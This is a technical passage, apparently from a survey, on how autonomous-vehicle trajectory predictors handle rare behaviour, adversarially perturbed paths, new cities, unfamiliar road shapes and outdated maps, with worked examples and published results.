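All three predictors have about twice the error on turns, although their designs differ considerably. Most of these turns are presumably legal and follow a lane, so the table measures how hard turning is to predict and provides little evidence about rule-breaking. Abrupt turns, such as a last-moment swerve across a junction, are much rarer. Only 860 of 681,968 recorded segments (about 0.13%) turned by 45 degrees or more within 1.5 seconds.

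Even when the network correctly ranks the lane path as most likely, relying on it can therefore be dangerous if it doesn't also keep a path for the late turn and give it a sensible probability. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the probabilities only for ranking the paths and did not check their calibration.

### Pedestrians who stop, run or turn back

Pedestrians can change direction more abruptly than cars. When Xu and colleagues plotted 50,000 of their compressed segments, pedestrians mostly moved slowly but turned in many directions, while cars and buses turned more regularly. They attribute this regularity to road layout and traffic rules.

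Suppose a predictor expects a pedestrian to continue as before. The table gives positions across the road after two seconds, assuming that people walk at 1.4 m/s, run at 3.5 m/s and change speed instantly.

| What the pedestrian does | Forecast position | True position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands on the kerb, then walks out | 0 m | 2.8 m | 2.8 m |
| Walks, then stops | 2.8 m | 0 m | 2.8 m |
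| Walks, then runs | 2.8 m | 7.0 m | 4.2 m |
| Walks, then turns back | 2.8 m | −2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| Stands on the kerb, then runs out | 0 m | 7.0 m | 7.0 m |

Each error exceeds 2 metres, the threshold for a miss on Argoverse 2. Turning back is a particular problem because the pedestrian had seemed to be leaving the danger area. For example, if a man has just walked out of the ego vehicle's lane, the forecast shows the lane clear and the vehicle can speed up. If he then turns back for a dropped phone, he returns to a lane the vehicle is about to enter.

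Predictions made separately for each pedestrian can be wrong about the group. Suppose five people are waiting at a red pedestrian signal, and each has a 10% chance of crossing anyway. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay put is $0.9^5$, or 59%, and the chance that all five cross is 1 in 100,000. If they always follow one person's lead, the chance that all five stay put is 90% and the chance that all five cross is 10%. A predictor that treats each person separately forecasts 10% for each of them in both cases. If the group follows one person, combining those forecasts as though they were independent gives a 41% chance that somebody crosses, when the true chance is 10%, and almost rules out all five crossing together.

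Abdel Madjid and colleagues list social norms and the relationships between people among the influences on how pedestrians move. When a father starts to cross, the child beside him is much more likely to follow than a stranger at the same distance, but positions and speeds alone may not distinguish the child from the stranger.

A sudden crossing can leave a car little time to react, as in a crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was driving at 17 mph past a queue of five stopped vehicles. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle, went to the front of it and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her with the right side of its front, causing minor injuries. These preliminary findings come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student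 Pedestrian* (2026), which does not cover what the car forecast or when its sensors first detected her.

A rough estimate suggests that there was little time for a better forecast of her path to help. If she ran at 3 m/s and came into view 3 metres from the point of impact, she would have been visible for one second, in which the car would travel 7.6 metres at its original speed. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes about 4 of those metres, which leaves less than half a second to detect her, forecast the crossing and apply the brakes. To gain more time, the system would have to allow for children it cannot yet detect, for example by slowing further beside a queue outside a school.

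### What if nobody had braked?

Recordings contain few crashes but many moments when somebody prevented one. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) look for these moments by asking what would have happened if a road user had carried on as before.

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 10 m/s and a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The driver brakes early and stops well short. The recording doesn't look dangerous because the car and the pedestrian never come close. But if the car had kept its speed, it would have reached the crosswalk 2.5 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out, perhaps while the pedestrian was still on it.

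The method scores both versions of events:

1. It finds the lane that each road user was following and extends their movement along it at constant speed, as a distracted driver might. For people without a lane, it extends the movement in a straight line.
2. It scores each path on its own, using measures such as speed, acceleration and departure from the lane.
3. It scores each pair of road users on how close they come to a collision, using measures such as the time left before they would collide.
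4. It does this for the recorded path and again for the extended one, always against the recorded paths of everyone else, and keeps the higher total.

With $\mathbf{s}_i$ as the recorded path of road user $i$, $\tilde{\mathbf{s}}_i$ as the extended one, $I$ as the individual score and $C$ as the score for a pair, the result is

$$S_i=\max\Big\{I(\mathbf{s}_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}C(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_j),\;\;I(\tilde{\mathbf{s}}_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}C(\tilde{\mathbf{s}}_i,\mathbf{s}_j)\Big\}$$

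Stoler and colleagues scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes, using a weighted sum over everyone in the scene, adjusted for how crowded it was. They withheld the highest-scoring 20% for testing and trained two predictors on the rest, MTR and the older, less accurate A-VRNN.

The collision rate here is the average number of times a forecast path runs into another road user's recorded path. It does not count real crashes. "Remedy" in the table means changes to training that Stoler and colleagues propose.

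| | Collision rate, familiar scenes | Collision rate, withheld scenes | Withheld scenes, with remedy | minFDE, withheld scenes | minFDE, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths | 0.005 | 0.017 | | | |
| MTR | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 1.59 m | 1.91 m |
| A-VRNN | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.093 | 5.55 m | 4.94 m |

The collision rate more than doubled for both predictors, but MTR's minFDE was 1.59 metres in both familiar and withheld scenes. The riskier scenes in ControlledShifts showed a similar but weaker pattern.

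The collision rate may have doubled because people pass closer to each other in the withheld scenes, rather than because the predictors found those scenes unfamiliar. The recorded paths also overlapped more than three times as often there, presumably for the same reason. A comparison with the random split supports this explanation. When MTR trained on risky and safe scenes alike, its collision rate on the test set was 0.061. When it trained only on the safer scenes, its average over both groups was 0.8 × 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.100 = 0.055, so leaving out the risky scenes did not make it worse overall. This calculation is only approximate because the published rates are averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but it suggests that most of the rise comes from tighter scenes.

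Considering hypothetical paths also made less difference than one might expect. When Stoler and colleagues scored scenes on the recorded paths alone, MTR's collision rate still rose by 115%, compared with 127% under the full method.

Their remedy gives more weight in training to road users with high scores, gives the network the score of the extended path as an extra input, and adds a loss term that favours whichever forecast path collides least with other road users' recorded paths. This reduced MTR's collision rate on the withheld scenes by 14%, undoing a quarter of the rise, and A-VRNN's by 6%, undoing about a tenth.

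The trade-off was a 20% higher minFDE for MTR. Without the collision term, the scores raised MTR's collision rate by 3%, whereas the collision term alone lowered it by 7%.

The collision term may be counterproductive for erratic drivers. It moves probability towards futures in which people avoid each other, as they usually do. But if a driver is about to run a red light into crossing traffic, the term may lower the probability of the collision path, which is the prediction the planner most needs.

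SafeShift therefore tests predictors on close interactions more than on rule-breaking. In the crosswalk example, the recorded driver brakes, so a forecast that the car will stop is correct. Testing a predictor on a driver who doesn't brake requires a recording of such a driver or an artificial scene.

### Altering the past on purpose

Another way to test a predictor is to change how a car moved just before the forecast. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) imagines an attacker who drives near an automated vehicle along a specially computed path. The path has to obey the laws of physics, and its purpose is to make the forecast as wrong as possible or to provoke unsafe driving. In a typical form of this test, a computer searches for small changes $\delta$ to the past positions that maximise the forecast error:

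$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert \hat{s}_t-f_t(\mathbf{x}+\delta)\big\rVert\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta_h\rVert\le\varepsilon\ \text{ at every past moment } h$$

Here $f_t$ is the forecast position at time $t$, $\hat{s}_t$ the true one, and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed. *AdvDO* (2022) shows that a computed change to one car's path can worsen the forecasts for other road users as well as for that car.

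A predictor that is accurate on ordinary data can still do badly when road users behave erratically. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares three types of model trained on real junction data. All three had similarly low errors on unaltered recordings, but altering the recordings affected some more than others. The paper concludes that a shortage of data did not cause the difference. However, similar errors on ordinary scenes don't rule out a shortage as the cause, because all three models may have had little training data resembling the altered paths.

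The main objection is that no real car would move this way. A limit on position allows changes that seem tiny but imply impossible driving. Suppose the input contains a position every 0.1 seconds, and the attack moves one of them forward by 10 centimetres. The acceleration around that point changes by

$$\frac{2\times0.1\ \text{m}}{(0.1\ \text{s})^2}=20\ \text{m/s}^2$$

which is about twice gravity. With a position only every half-second, the same 10 centimetres changes it by 0.8 m/s², which a driver could easily produce. However, widely spaced positions also leave room for impossible movement in between. *AdvDO* names this as a reason why it is difficult to judge whether an altered path is realistic. Hagenus and colleagues describe a partial solution, which is to reconstruct a detailed path between the recorded points and alter that.

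*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) instead alters the car's steering and acceleration, so that a real car could follow the resulting path, and limits how far the car's later positions may change. Keeping the movement realistic can greatly reduce the forecast error that an attack causes. An earlier method intended to be realistic still needed steering and acceleration too extreme for a real vehicle. Some of the large errors reported in this literature may therefore be a poor guide to errors in real traffic.

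Because the search looks for the worst case, it may find a drivable path that an ordinary driver would almost never take. The results therefore do not estimate how often forecasts fail, but they are still useful as a check for deliberate attacks and as a sign that a forecast depends on details that should not matter.

These tests also differ from the red-light case in a more basic way, because they make a road user's past motion slightly unusual but leave its true future motion unchanged. A driver who runs a red light moves normally beforehand, so even a predictor that ignored every small disturbance in its input would forecast that the car will stop.

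Training on altered paths can make a predictor less sensitive, but Hagenus and colleagues found that it often reduces accuracy on unaltered scenes. Mixing altered and unaltered examples can limit this loss. The training may also remove useful sensitivity, because a slight hesitation or drift to one side is sometimes the only early sign of what a driver is about to do.

### Learning a local style from a few recordings

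A predictor may be able to adapt to behaviour that is unusual only by the standards of the cities it was trained on. Stoler and colleagues mention few-shot adaptation, which uses a few new examples, and motion style transfer among the existing remedies for a change of domain. Style transfer relies on the distinction *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* draws between what holds everywhere and what is local, so only the part of the network that represents local habits should need to change.

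One common way to keep the change small is a low-rank update. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with 128 rows and 128 columns, it has 16,384 weights. Adaptation leaves $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

With $B$ of size 128 × 4 and $A$ of size 4 × 128, the network has only 1,024 new weights to learn, so training on a few recordings is less likely to overwrite what it learned from many others.

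How few recordings are enough depends on how common the behaviour is. Recall the town where half of the drivers at a junction turn left, while the predictor expects 10%. Suppose we treat the old estimate $\pi_0$ as if it rested on $m$ observations, and then observe $n$ local drivers, of whom $k$ turn left. The updated estimate is

$$\hat{\pi}=\frac{m\,\pi_0+k}{m+n}$$

With $m=20$, the estimate rises from 10% to 30% after 20 local drivers, and to 46% after 200. Red-light running is much harder to learn. If 1 in 50 drivers in the new town runs red lights, there is a 67% chance that none of 20 drivers approaching a red light will run it. Adaptation from a few examples is therefore useful for customs that appear in half of all queues, but of little use for rare violations.

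Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that brief retraining can work. Their network, trained only on Argoverse 2, had a minFDE of 1.24 metres on the older Argoverse 1. After ten rounds of further training on Argoverse 1, the better of two versions reached 0.92 metres, almost the same as a network trained on that dataset from the start (0.91). But the two datasets differ in the length of their recordings and in what they record about each road user, so the improvement may reflect adaptation to the format and is not specific evidence about driving style.

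### Do people behave differently around driverless cars?

The presence of an automated vehicle could also change how people behave. Pedestrians weigh the time they save by crossing now against the risk that the driver will not stop. If they learn that a driverless car always stops, that risk almost disappears and they may step into smaller gaps. Others may hold back because there is no driver to make eye contact with. Drivers might cut in front of a car they expect to give way, or fail to anticipate that it will brake where a human would not.

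Any of these reactions would be a conditional shift if the predictor has no input for how people perceive the ego vehicle. The effect could be hard to find in the usual datasets. Argoverse 2 comes from test vehicles with visible sensors, so it already includes people's reactions to such cars, but it doesn't include reactions to an empty driver's seat if someone was behind the wheel. Drones filmed the traffic in INTERACTION, so road users had no such car to react to.

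In a field study, researchers can isolate the effect by driving the same car along the same streets, with the driver visible on some trips and hidden on others, and comparing how often pedestrians cross in front of it when the gap is the same. If 5% cross in front of the visible driver and 10% in front of the apparently empty car, the researchers would need about 430 encounters of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Surveys take less effort, but people may not know how they would act in a hurry.

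The Cruise crash cannot settle the question. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the Prius driver was reacting to the Cruise car having no driver, and the Prius driver could have been speeding in the turn lane for other reasons.

People's reactions to driverless cars may also change over time. Those who meet one for the first time may stare at it or test it, while those who pass several a day may ignore them or exploit their caution. A predictor trained on the first year's recordings would then have learned reactions that are already becoming less common. Changes to the vehicles' own software can also alter how people react, because they can get away with more when a fleet begins to give way more readily.

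## What happens in a new city or on an unfamiliar road layout?

Driving habits also vary from place to place, so a vehicle in a new city encounters unfamiliar habits, roads and rules all at once. Its predictor's error usually rises, and finding out which of these changes caused the rise is harder than measuring it.

### Six changes at once

| What changes | Example | What the predictor would need |
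|---|---|---|
| Road geometry | Tighter bends, five-way junctions | Training on similar shapes, or a description in which they look alike |
| Speed limits | A wide street with a limit of 25 mph instead of 40 | The limit as an input |
| Side of the road | Right turns cross oncoming traffic in Singapore, left turns do in Boston | Examples of drivers giving way on the other side |
| Signals | A separate green arrow for turning traffic | The state of the arrow |
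| Customs | Drivers accept smaller gaps when merging | Local recordings |
| Recording method | Other sensors, tracking software, map format or choice of scenes | Data in one format and of similar quality |

When researchers train a model on one public dataset and test it on another from a different city, they cannot avoid a change in recording method as well. A company that sends its own cars to a new city keeps the recording method mostly the same, because it brings its own sensors and map software.

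Recordings from the same city can differ between datasets. Argoverse 1 covers parts of Pittsburgh and Miami (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021, *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*), and Argoverse 2 also includes both cities. But Argoverse 1 provides two seconds of history for a three-second forecast (Xu and colleagues), while Argoverse 2 provides five seconds for a six-second forecast.

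The recordings also differ in quality. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, found irregular timing in 23% of the Argoverse 1 tracks, including tracks that are nominally five seconds long but last up to 25.6 seconds. One component of the noise in vehicle positions was nearly four times as large in Argoverse 1 as in Argoverse 2.

### Putting two datasets into one format

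*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) converts four datasets, nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo's and nuPlan, to a common format. The software cuts every recording to eight seconds and lets the user choose how much of that is history. It drops details that only some datasets contain, such as vehicle size, and respaces the map points to half a metre, since the original spacing ranges from 0.2 to 2 metres. Feng and colleagues then ran the same three predictors, AutoBot, MTR and Wayformer, on all four datasets.

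The paper reports a large drop in accuracy whenever a predictor was tested on a dataset it had not trained on. Training on all the datasets together, more than two million examples from 15 cities, improved accuracy substantially and put the predictor first on the nuScenes leaderboard without any change to the network. The paper attributes the improvement to the diversity of the recordings as well as their number. The combined training data included nuScenes itself, so the leaderboard result does not show that data from elsewhere can replace local recordings.

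Yao aligned Argoverse 2 and Waymo more strictly. In the aligned versions, both datasets provide five seconds of history and one road user to forecast, and the map contains only lane centre lines and crosswalks. All scores cover the next 4.1 seconds, because Waymo's recordings end there. Removing the other map details hardly affected accuracy on Argoverse 2, which suggests that the alignment itself did little to reduce accuracy.

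Even in a common format, maps differ in how each company drew them. Waymo's lane segments are longer and more curved, which Yao attributes to how the maps were made. Argoverse 2 stores a straight segment as two end points, while Waymo stores many points along it. A network that reads raw points could treat the same street as two different scenes.

Aligning datasets can also create a conditional shift. Yao's common format omits speed limits and traffic lights, so if these differ between the datasets, the same input leads to different behaviour.

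### Trained on one dataset and tested on the other

Yao et al. (2024) trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) added the reverse, training on Waymo and testing on Argoverse 2. The figures below come from the thesis, which repeats both experiments with slightly different settings.

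Two of the predictors, QCNet and Forecast-MAE (FMAE), come from other groups and represent paths and maps as lists of points. The other two are versions of Yao's network, Everything Polynomial (EP), which represents both as smooth curves. EP-Q uses QCNet's training method, and EP-F uses FMAE's. The table shows minADE over six paths, with the increase from the familiar to the unfamiliar dataset in brackets.

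| Predictor | Weights | Argoverse 2, familiar | Trained on Argoverse 2, tested on Waymo | Waymo, familiar | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.400 m | 0.516 m (+0.116 m, 29%) | 0.348 m | 0.678 m (+0.330 m, 95%) |
| FMAE | 1.9 million | 0.423 m | 0.718 m (+0.295 m, 70%) | 0.374 m | 0.699 m (+0.325 m, 87%) |
| EP-F | 0.3 million | 0.476 m | 0.608 m (+0.132 m, 28%) | 0.369 m | 0.687 m (+0.318 m, 86%) |
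| EP-Q | 0.3 million | 0.491 m | 0.530 m (+0.039 m, 8%) | 0.359 m | 0.611 m (+0.252 m, 70%) |

EP-Q had the smallest rise in error in both directions. It was the least accurate of the four on familiar Argoverse 2 scenes, yet on Waymo it nearly matched QCNet, which has about 25 times as many weights. For the single most likely path on Waymo, EP-Q's average error was 1.14 metres, compared with 1.32 for QCNet.

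Yao's conclusion that EP-Q performed best of all on Waymo holds for the most likely path, but QCNet was still slightly more accurate over six paths. When the training and test datasets were swapped, EP-Q had the lowest error on every measure.

A network whose error rises less on a new dataset can still be less accurate there. Yao also trained each network only on the designated road user in each scene, ignoring the recorded futures of everyone else. FMAE's error then rose by 0.279 metres (61.5%) on Waymo, compared with 0.295 metres (70%) when it learned from everyone. These figures imply that the restricted version had errors of about 0.45 metres on Argoverse 2 and 0.73 metres on Waymo, both higher than the ordinary version's.

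### Paths as polynomials

A five-second history at ten positions per second consists of 50 points, or 100 numbers. EP replaces them with a polynomial curve controlled by six points:

$$\mathbf{p}(\tau)=\sum_{n=0}^{N}\binom{N}{n}\,\tau^{n}(1-\tau)^{N-n}\,\mathbf{w}_n$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 at the start of the history to 1 at the end, and $N$ is the degree, in this case five. The curve starts at control point $\mathbf{w}_0$, ends at $\mathbf{w}_N$ and bends towards the points in between. The six control points take only 12 numbers. EP uses degree three for pieces of map and degree six for the forecast.

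The curve cannot follow every jitter in the data. If tracking software places a car ten centimetres too far forward for a tenth of a second, a list of points includes that jump, but the curve smooths it out. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (2024) argues that such rapid fluctuations in point lists can lead to overfitting, where a network learns accidental details of its training data.

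Restricting paths to polynomials loses little accuracy on real movement. Yao found that a degree-six polynomial fits eight seconds of a Waymo vehicle's path with an average error of 3.7 centimetres along the road and 1.6 centimetres across it, many times smaller than forecast errors.

Polynomials also make the two maps look more alike, because a straight segment has four control points whether the original contained two points or twenty. Some of EP's advantage may therefore come from removing differences in format, which would matter less to a company that uses the same mapping software in every city. The filter that turns raw positions into curves also uses noise estimates made separately for each dataset, so EP's input was presumably adjusted to Waymo before the test. A manufacturer could make the same adjustment for a real vehicle by measuring how noisy its sensors are.

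Polynomials explain only part of EP-Q's success. EP-F uses the same curves but had an error of 0.608 metres on Waymo, against EP-Q's 0.530. The two models differ mainly in their training task. EP-Q is trained to forecast six paths for every road user, each from that road user's own position. EP-F does this only for the designated road user and forecasts a single path for each of the others.

QCNet also benefited from training on all road users. The final error of its most likely path rose by 1.07 metres on Waymo, instead of 1.80. The designated road users in Argoverse 2 are a special selection, so training on the others as well exposes a network to a wider range of movement in the same recordings.

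### Why the two directions disagree

Waymo's training set is more than twice as large, so Yao and colleagues expected models trained on it to cope better with an unfamiliar dataset. The table seems to show the opposite, and Yao offers three possible reasons:

- Argoverse 2 is noisier. Smoothing helps when a model trains on noisy data and is tested on clean data, but may help less the other way round.
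- The Waymo task became easier. Waymo selected road users who were about to do something other than drive straight at constant speed. Lengthening the history from 1.1 to 5 seconds means that the interesting manoeuvre may already be over when the forecast begins.
- All the networks used settings that earlier work had tuned for Argoverse 2.

Yao did not test these explanations separately. The rise in the table is between two different test sets, so it includes any difference in how hard they are. The published figures also allow a comparison of two models on the same test set, one trained on that dataset and one trained on the other.

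| Predictor | Extra error on Waymo after training on Argoverse 2 | Extra error on Argoverse 2 after training on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 48% | 70% |
| FMAE | 92% | 65% |
| EP-F | 65% | 44% |
| EP-Q | 48% | 24% |

For three of the four predictors, training on Waymo was better preparation for Argoverse 2 than training on Argoverse 2 was for Waymo, as one would expect because Waymo is the larger dataset. QCNet was the exception. It was also the network that Yao had to restrict to the nearest 50 road users and 150 map elements when training on Waymo, because the full scenes did not fit in memory.

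This comparison is also biased, because the locally trained Waymo models had more than twice as many training examples as the models they are compared with, which makes the values in the first column larger. Still, the original result is probably surprising mainly because Argoverse 2 is the harder test.

The experiment is better evidence about a change of dataset than about a change of city. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Detroit among Waymo's cities, and Argoverse 2 includes Detroit too. Waymo recorded in Mountain View as well, which is next to Palo Alto, one of Argoverse 2's cities. A cleaner test would use one company's recordings and withhold whole cities from training. The Shifts dataset does this, although its test set also includes snow.

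### Driving on the other side

Traffic drives on the right in all the cities in Yao's experiment. Zong and colleagues trained on Pittsburgh and tested on nuScenes, which combines data from Boston with data from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Their test therefore includes a change of side, but an average over the two cities cannot isolate its effect.

Much of what a predictor learns in one city should still apply in another. The map gives the direction of each lane, so a car that keeps to its lane is as easy to forecast in Singapore as in Boston. Turns are more likely to cause errors. In right-hand traffic, a driver turning right crosses no oncoming lane and rarely has to wait. A predictor that learned this in Pittsburgh could forecast that a car turning right in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, will go at once even when it has to wait for a gap in oncoming traffic.

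Researchers could isolate the effect of driving side by testing the original predictor on mirrored versions of the Pittsburgh recordings. Reversing the sign of every sideways coordinate and heading would produce left-hand traffic with the same road shapes, driving habits and sensors. Researchers could also train on these mirrored scenes without making new recordings.

The mirrored scenes would differ somewhat from real traffic in a left-driving country. Most US states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, so the mirrored traffic would turn left on red, which Britain forbids. A predictor trained only on mirrored American data would forecast that some British drivers turning left will move off before the light turns green.

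### Bending the road on purpose

To isolate road shape, Bahari and colleagues kept the traffic of Argoverse 1 and changed the road ahead. Their method shifts each point of the map sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead it lies:

$$(x,\;y)\;\rightarrow\;(x,\;y+f(x-b))$$

Here $x$ is the distance ahead of the vehicle and $y$ the distance to the side. The road stays unchanged behind the vehicle and for the first $b = 5$ metres ahead. The function $f$ produces a single bend, two opposite bends or a wavy road. In one published example of a single bend, $f$ grows as $0.002\,x^3$ for 10 metres and then continues in a straight line. A point 30 metres ahead moves 11 metres to the side, so a forecast that continued straight ahead would end far outside the lane.

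For each recorded scene, a search tried 60 versions of the road and kept the one that put the largest share of the forecast outside the drivable area. The "hard" off-road rate is the share of scenes with at least one forecast position outside that area, and the "soft" rate is the share of all forecast positions outside it.

| Predictor | Hard rate, original roads | Hard rate, altered roads | Soft rate, altered roads |
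|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% | 43% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% | 22% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% | 23% |
| Rule that follows the lane centre | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figure of "more than 60%" often quoted from this work is the hard rate, a worst-case measure. It means that for most scenes the search could find some bend on which the predictor fails. Failures would be much rarer on a road picked at random. A forecast also counts as a failure if only its last position is a few centimetres over the edge of the road.

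The altered scenes also differ from real ones in lane width and approach speed. Shifting points sideways narrows the road where it runs at an angle to its original direction. In the example above, a 3.5-metre lane shrinks to 3.0 metres after the bend, so forecasts leave it more easily. The vehicle may also approach the bend too fast, because Bahari and colleagues slow it down only if the tyres could not hold the road. They set the limit at $v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g R}$, with a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.7. The tightest part of the example bend has a radius $R$ of about 13 metres, which permits 9.3 m/s. A driver who keeps the sideways acceleration to 4 m/s² would take it at 7.1 m/s. The predictor's input therefore sometimes includes an approach speed that suggests no bend is coming.

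The lane-following rule's perfect score shows that a path along the altered road exists. It does not show that the rule forecasts well, because a rule that always follows the lane never leaves the road, even when a real driver does.

Bahari and colleagues answered part of the criticism by searching public maps for real roads similar to their altered scenes. They took 20,000 samples from each of four places, including New York and Paris, and found that LaneGCN's forecast left the road in some of the closest matches. This shows that such failures can happen on real layouts, but not how often they happen.

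Ten more rounds of training on a mixture of original and altered scenes reduced LaneGCN's hard rate by 30% and its soft rate by 40%, with no loss of accuracy on the original data. The altered training and test roads came from the same family of functions, so the gain on other kinds of unfamiliar road may be smaller. *Stay on Track* later achieved a much larger reduction on the same kind of test by changing the coordinates the predictor uses.

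### Measuring along the lane

Motional's lane-based predictor uses Frenet coordinates, which are the distance $s$ along a centre line and the distance $d$ to the side of it. For example, a car might drive at 10 m/s along the middle of its lane, once on a straight road and once on a left-hand bend with a 30-metre radius.

| Time | Position on the straight road | Position on the bend | $(s, d)$ on both |
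|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (9.8, 1.7) | (10, 0) |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (18.6, 6.4) | (20, 0) |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (25.2, 13.8) | (30, 0) |

The two paths end almost 15 metres apart in ordinary coordinates but are identical in Frenet coordinates, so a network trained only on straight roads can also forecast the path around the bend.

Ye, Zhou and Wang tested this on Argoverse 1 in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* (2023). They described each scene with 21 features, mostly of the lanes, sorted the scenes into ten clusters and withheld three from training. For each vehicle, they chose the centre line that best matched its recent path in position and shape, and converted the coordinates to Frenét coordinates along that line. They then retrained five predictors. The table gives minFDE over six predicted paths.

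| Predictor | Familiar shapes | Unseen shapes | Familiar shapes, Frenet | Unseen shapes, Frenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN + map | 1.39 m | 3.75 m | 1.72 m | 2.02 m |
| LSTM + map | 4.42 m | 4.73 m | 4.43 m | 4.45 m |
| WIMP | 1.12 m | 1.25 m | 1.13 m | 1.15 m |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 m | 1.16 m | 1.10 m | 1.12 m |
| HiVT | 1.21 m | 1.38 m | 1.24 m | 1.26 m |

Frenet coordinates reduced the error of the three stronger predictors, WIMP, LaneGCN and HiVT, by 3% to 9% on unseen shapes and raised it by at most 2.4% on familiar ones. The error of NN + map, a much simpler design, fell far more on unseen shapes but rose by 24% on familiar ones.

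LaneGCN gained least from the new coordinates because, as Ye and colleagues explain, it already uses the relative positions of the centre lines. Even without the new coordinates, it was more accurate on unseen shapes than HiVT was with them. How a network processes the map can therefore matter more than converting the coordinates beforehand.

The method depends on choosing the right centre line, but at a fork you cannot tell from the car's recent path which lane it will take. Suppose two lanes coincide up to a junction and then separate at an angle of 30 degrees. If the software picks the left lane and the driver takes the right one, the car is 10 metres from the chosen centre line 20 metres after the junction. In the new coordinates, this ordinary turn looks like a car leaving the road. The predictor can still forecast it, but it has to learn the shape of each fork from examples, which the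 coordinates were meant to avoid.

Straightening the road can also hide a reason to slow down. A car at 15 m/s cannot comfortably take the bend in the example, which has a 30-metre radius, because the sideways acceleration would be 7.5 m/s². If the network receives only the straightened scene, the bend appears straight and it will predict too high a speed. The curvature must therefore be supplied as a separate input.

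Frenet coordinates give no help with road users who have no lane, such as the pedestrian on the motorway.

### Physical constraints

Steering and inertia work the same way in every city, so some researchers build the physics of a car into the predictor. Zong and colleagues use the bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel:

$$\dot{x}=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot{y}=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot{\theta}=\frac{v\tan\delta}{L},\qquad \dot{v}=a$$

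The vehicle's position $(x,y)$ changes at speed $v$ in the direction of its heading $\theta$. How fast the heading changes depends on the steering angle $\delta$ and the wheelbase $L$, and the acceleration $a$ changes the speed. The vehicle cannot slide sideways on a path that satisfies these equations.

The equations still allow impossible driving. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering angle of 30 degrees, the car turns in a circle of radius 4.8 metres. At 10 m/s, that requires a sideways acceleration of about 20 m/s², twice the acceleration due to gravity. Ruling this out requires a limit on tyre friction, like the one Bahari and colleagues used.

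Zong and colleagues' network also does not strictly follow the physics equations. It predicts the rates of change of heading and speed directly and uses them to produce an initial path. Further layers combine this path with information about the scene to produce the final forecast, which need not obey the bicycle model.

A second part of their design is meant to make the network ignore local map details. During training, it replaces half of the internal map features with random numbers and penalises any change in the forecast. The aim is to concentrate general knowledge in the other half. Zong and colleagues report clearly better accuracy than competing methods in two tests on unfamiliar data, one training on Pittsburgh data and testing on nuScenes, the other training on Waymo and testing on nuPlan. Because the network combines both ideas, these results do not show how much the physics contributed.

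More generally, physics alone is unlikely to help much because it does not indicate which path a driver will take. At the junction with the hatchback, going straight and turning left are both physically possible, and the equations can only improve the shape of each path.

### More data, better coordinates or physics?

Training on recordings from the new place seems to help most. On Yao's test sets, a locally trained model had 20% to 48% lower error than the same model trained on the other dataset. Part of that benefit comes from matching the recording method, so a company that keeps its sensors should expect a smaller improvement.

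The next option is to make better use of existing recordings. The final error of QCNet's most likely path on Waymo was about 22% lower when the model was trained on every road user instead of one per scene. This takes more computing time but no new driving.

Better coordinates are worth using for unfamiliar road shapes, where they remove most of the remaining loss for the predictors that Ye and colleagues tested. They also do little harm on familiar roads. But they cannot help with a local custom, such as accepting smaller gaps, because changing the coordinates does not change how people drive. Of these methods, adding physics has the weakest case on accuracy, but it may still be worth including to stop the planner from reacting to paths that no car could follow.

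This ranking combines results from different datasets and measures, so the order is more reliable than the size of the differences. It is also based on average error, and none of these experiments measured whether the forecasts became appropriately less certain on the unfamiliar data.

### When the map is out of date

Roadworks can change the layout of a familiar street overnight. Yao points out that his models receive only lanes, crosswalks and the movements of road users as inputs, not barriers or construction layouts. If cones close a lane, the map given to such a predictor still shows it as open.

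Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s in the lane beside the ego vehicle, 40 metres before the cones. It will reach them in 2.7 seconds and has to brake or move over before then. The predictor has no information about the cones and forecasts that the car will carry on in its lane, so nothing in the forecast requires the planner to leave a gap. This is a conditional shift. Frenet coordinates would not improve the forecast, because they follow the closed lane.

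The ego vehicle may detect the cones and stay out of the closed lane while its predictor still forecasts that other vehicles will enter it. To avoid this error, the predictor also needs the closure as an input. Yao suggests a map of physically blocked areas, or features learned directly from the sensors. Without such an input, the best evidence is the movement of other traffic. If three cars have just merged at the same point, their tracks suggest that the next one will too, but there are no earlier tracks to use when the first car arrives on an empty road.

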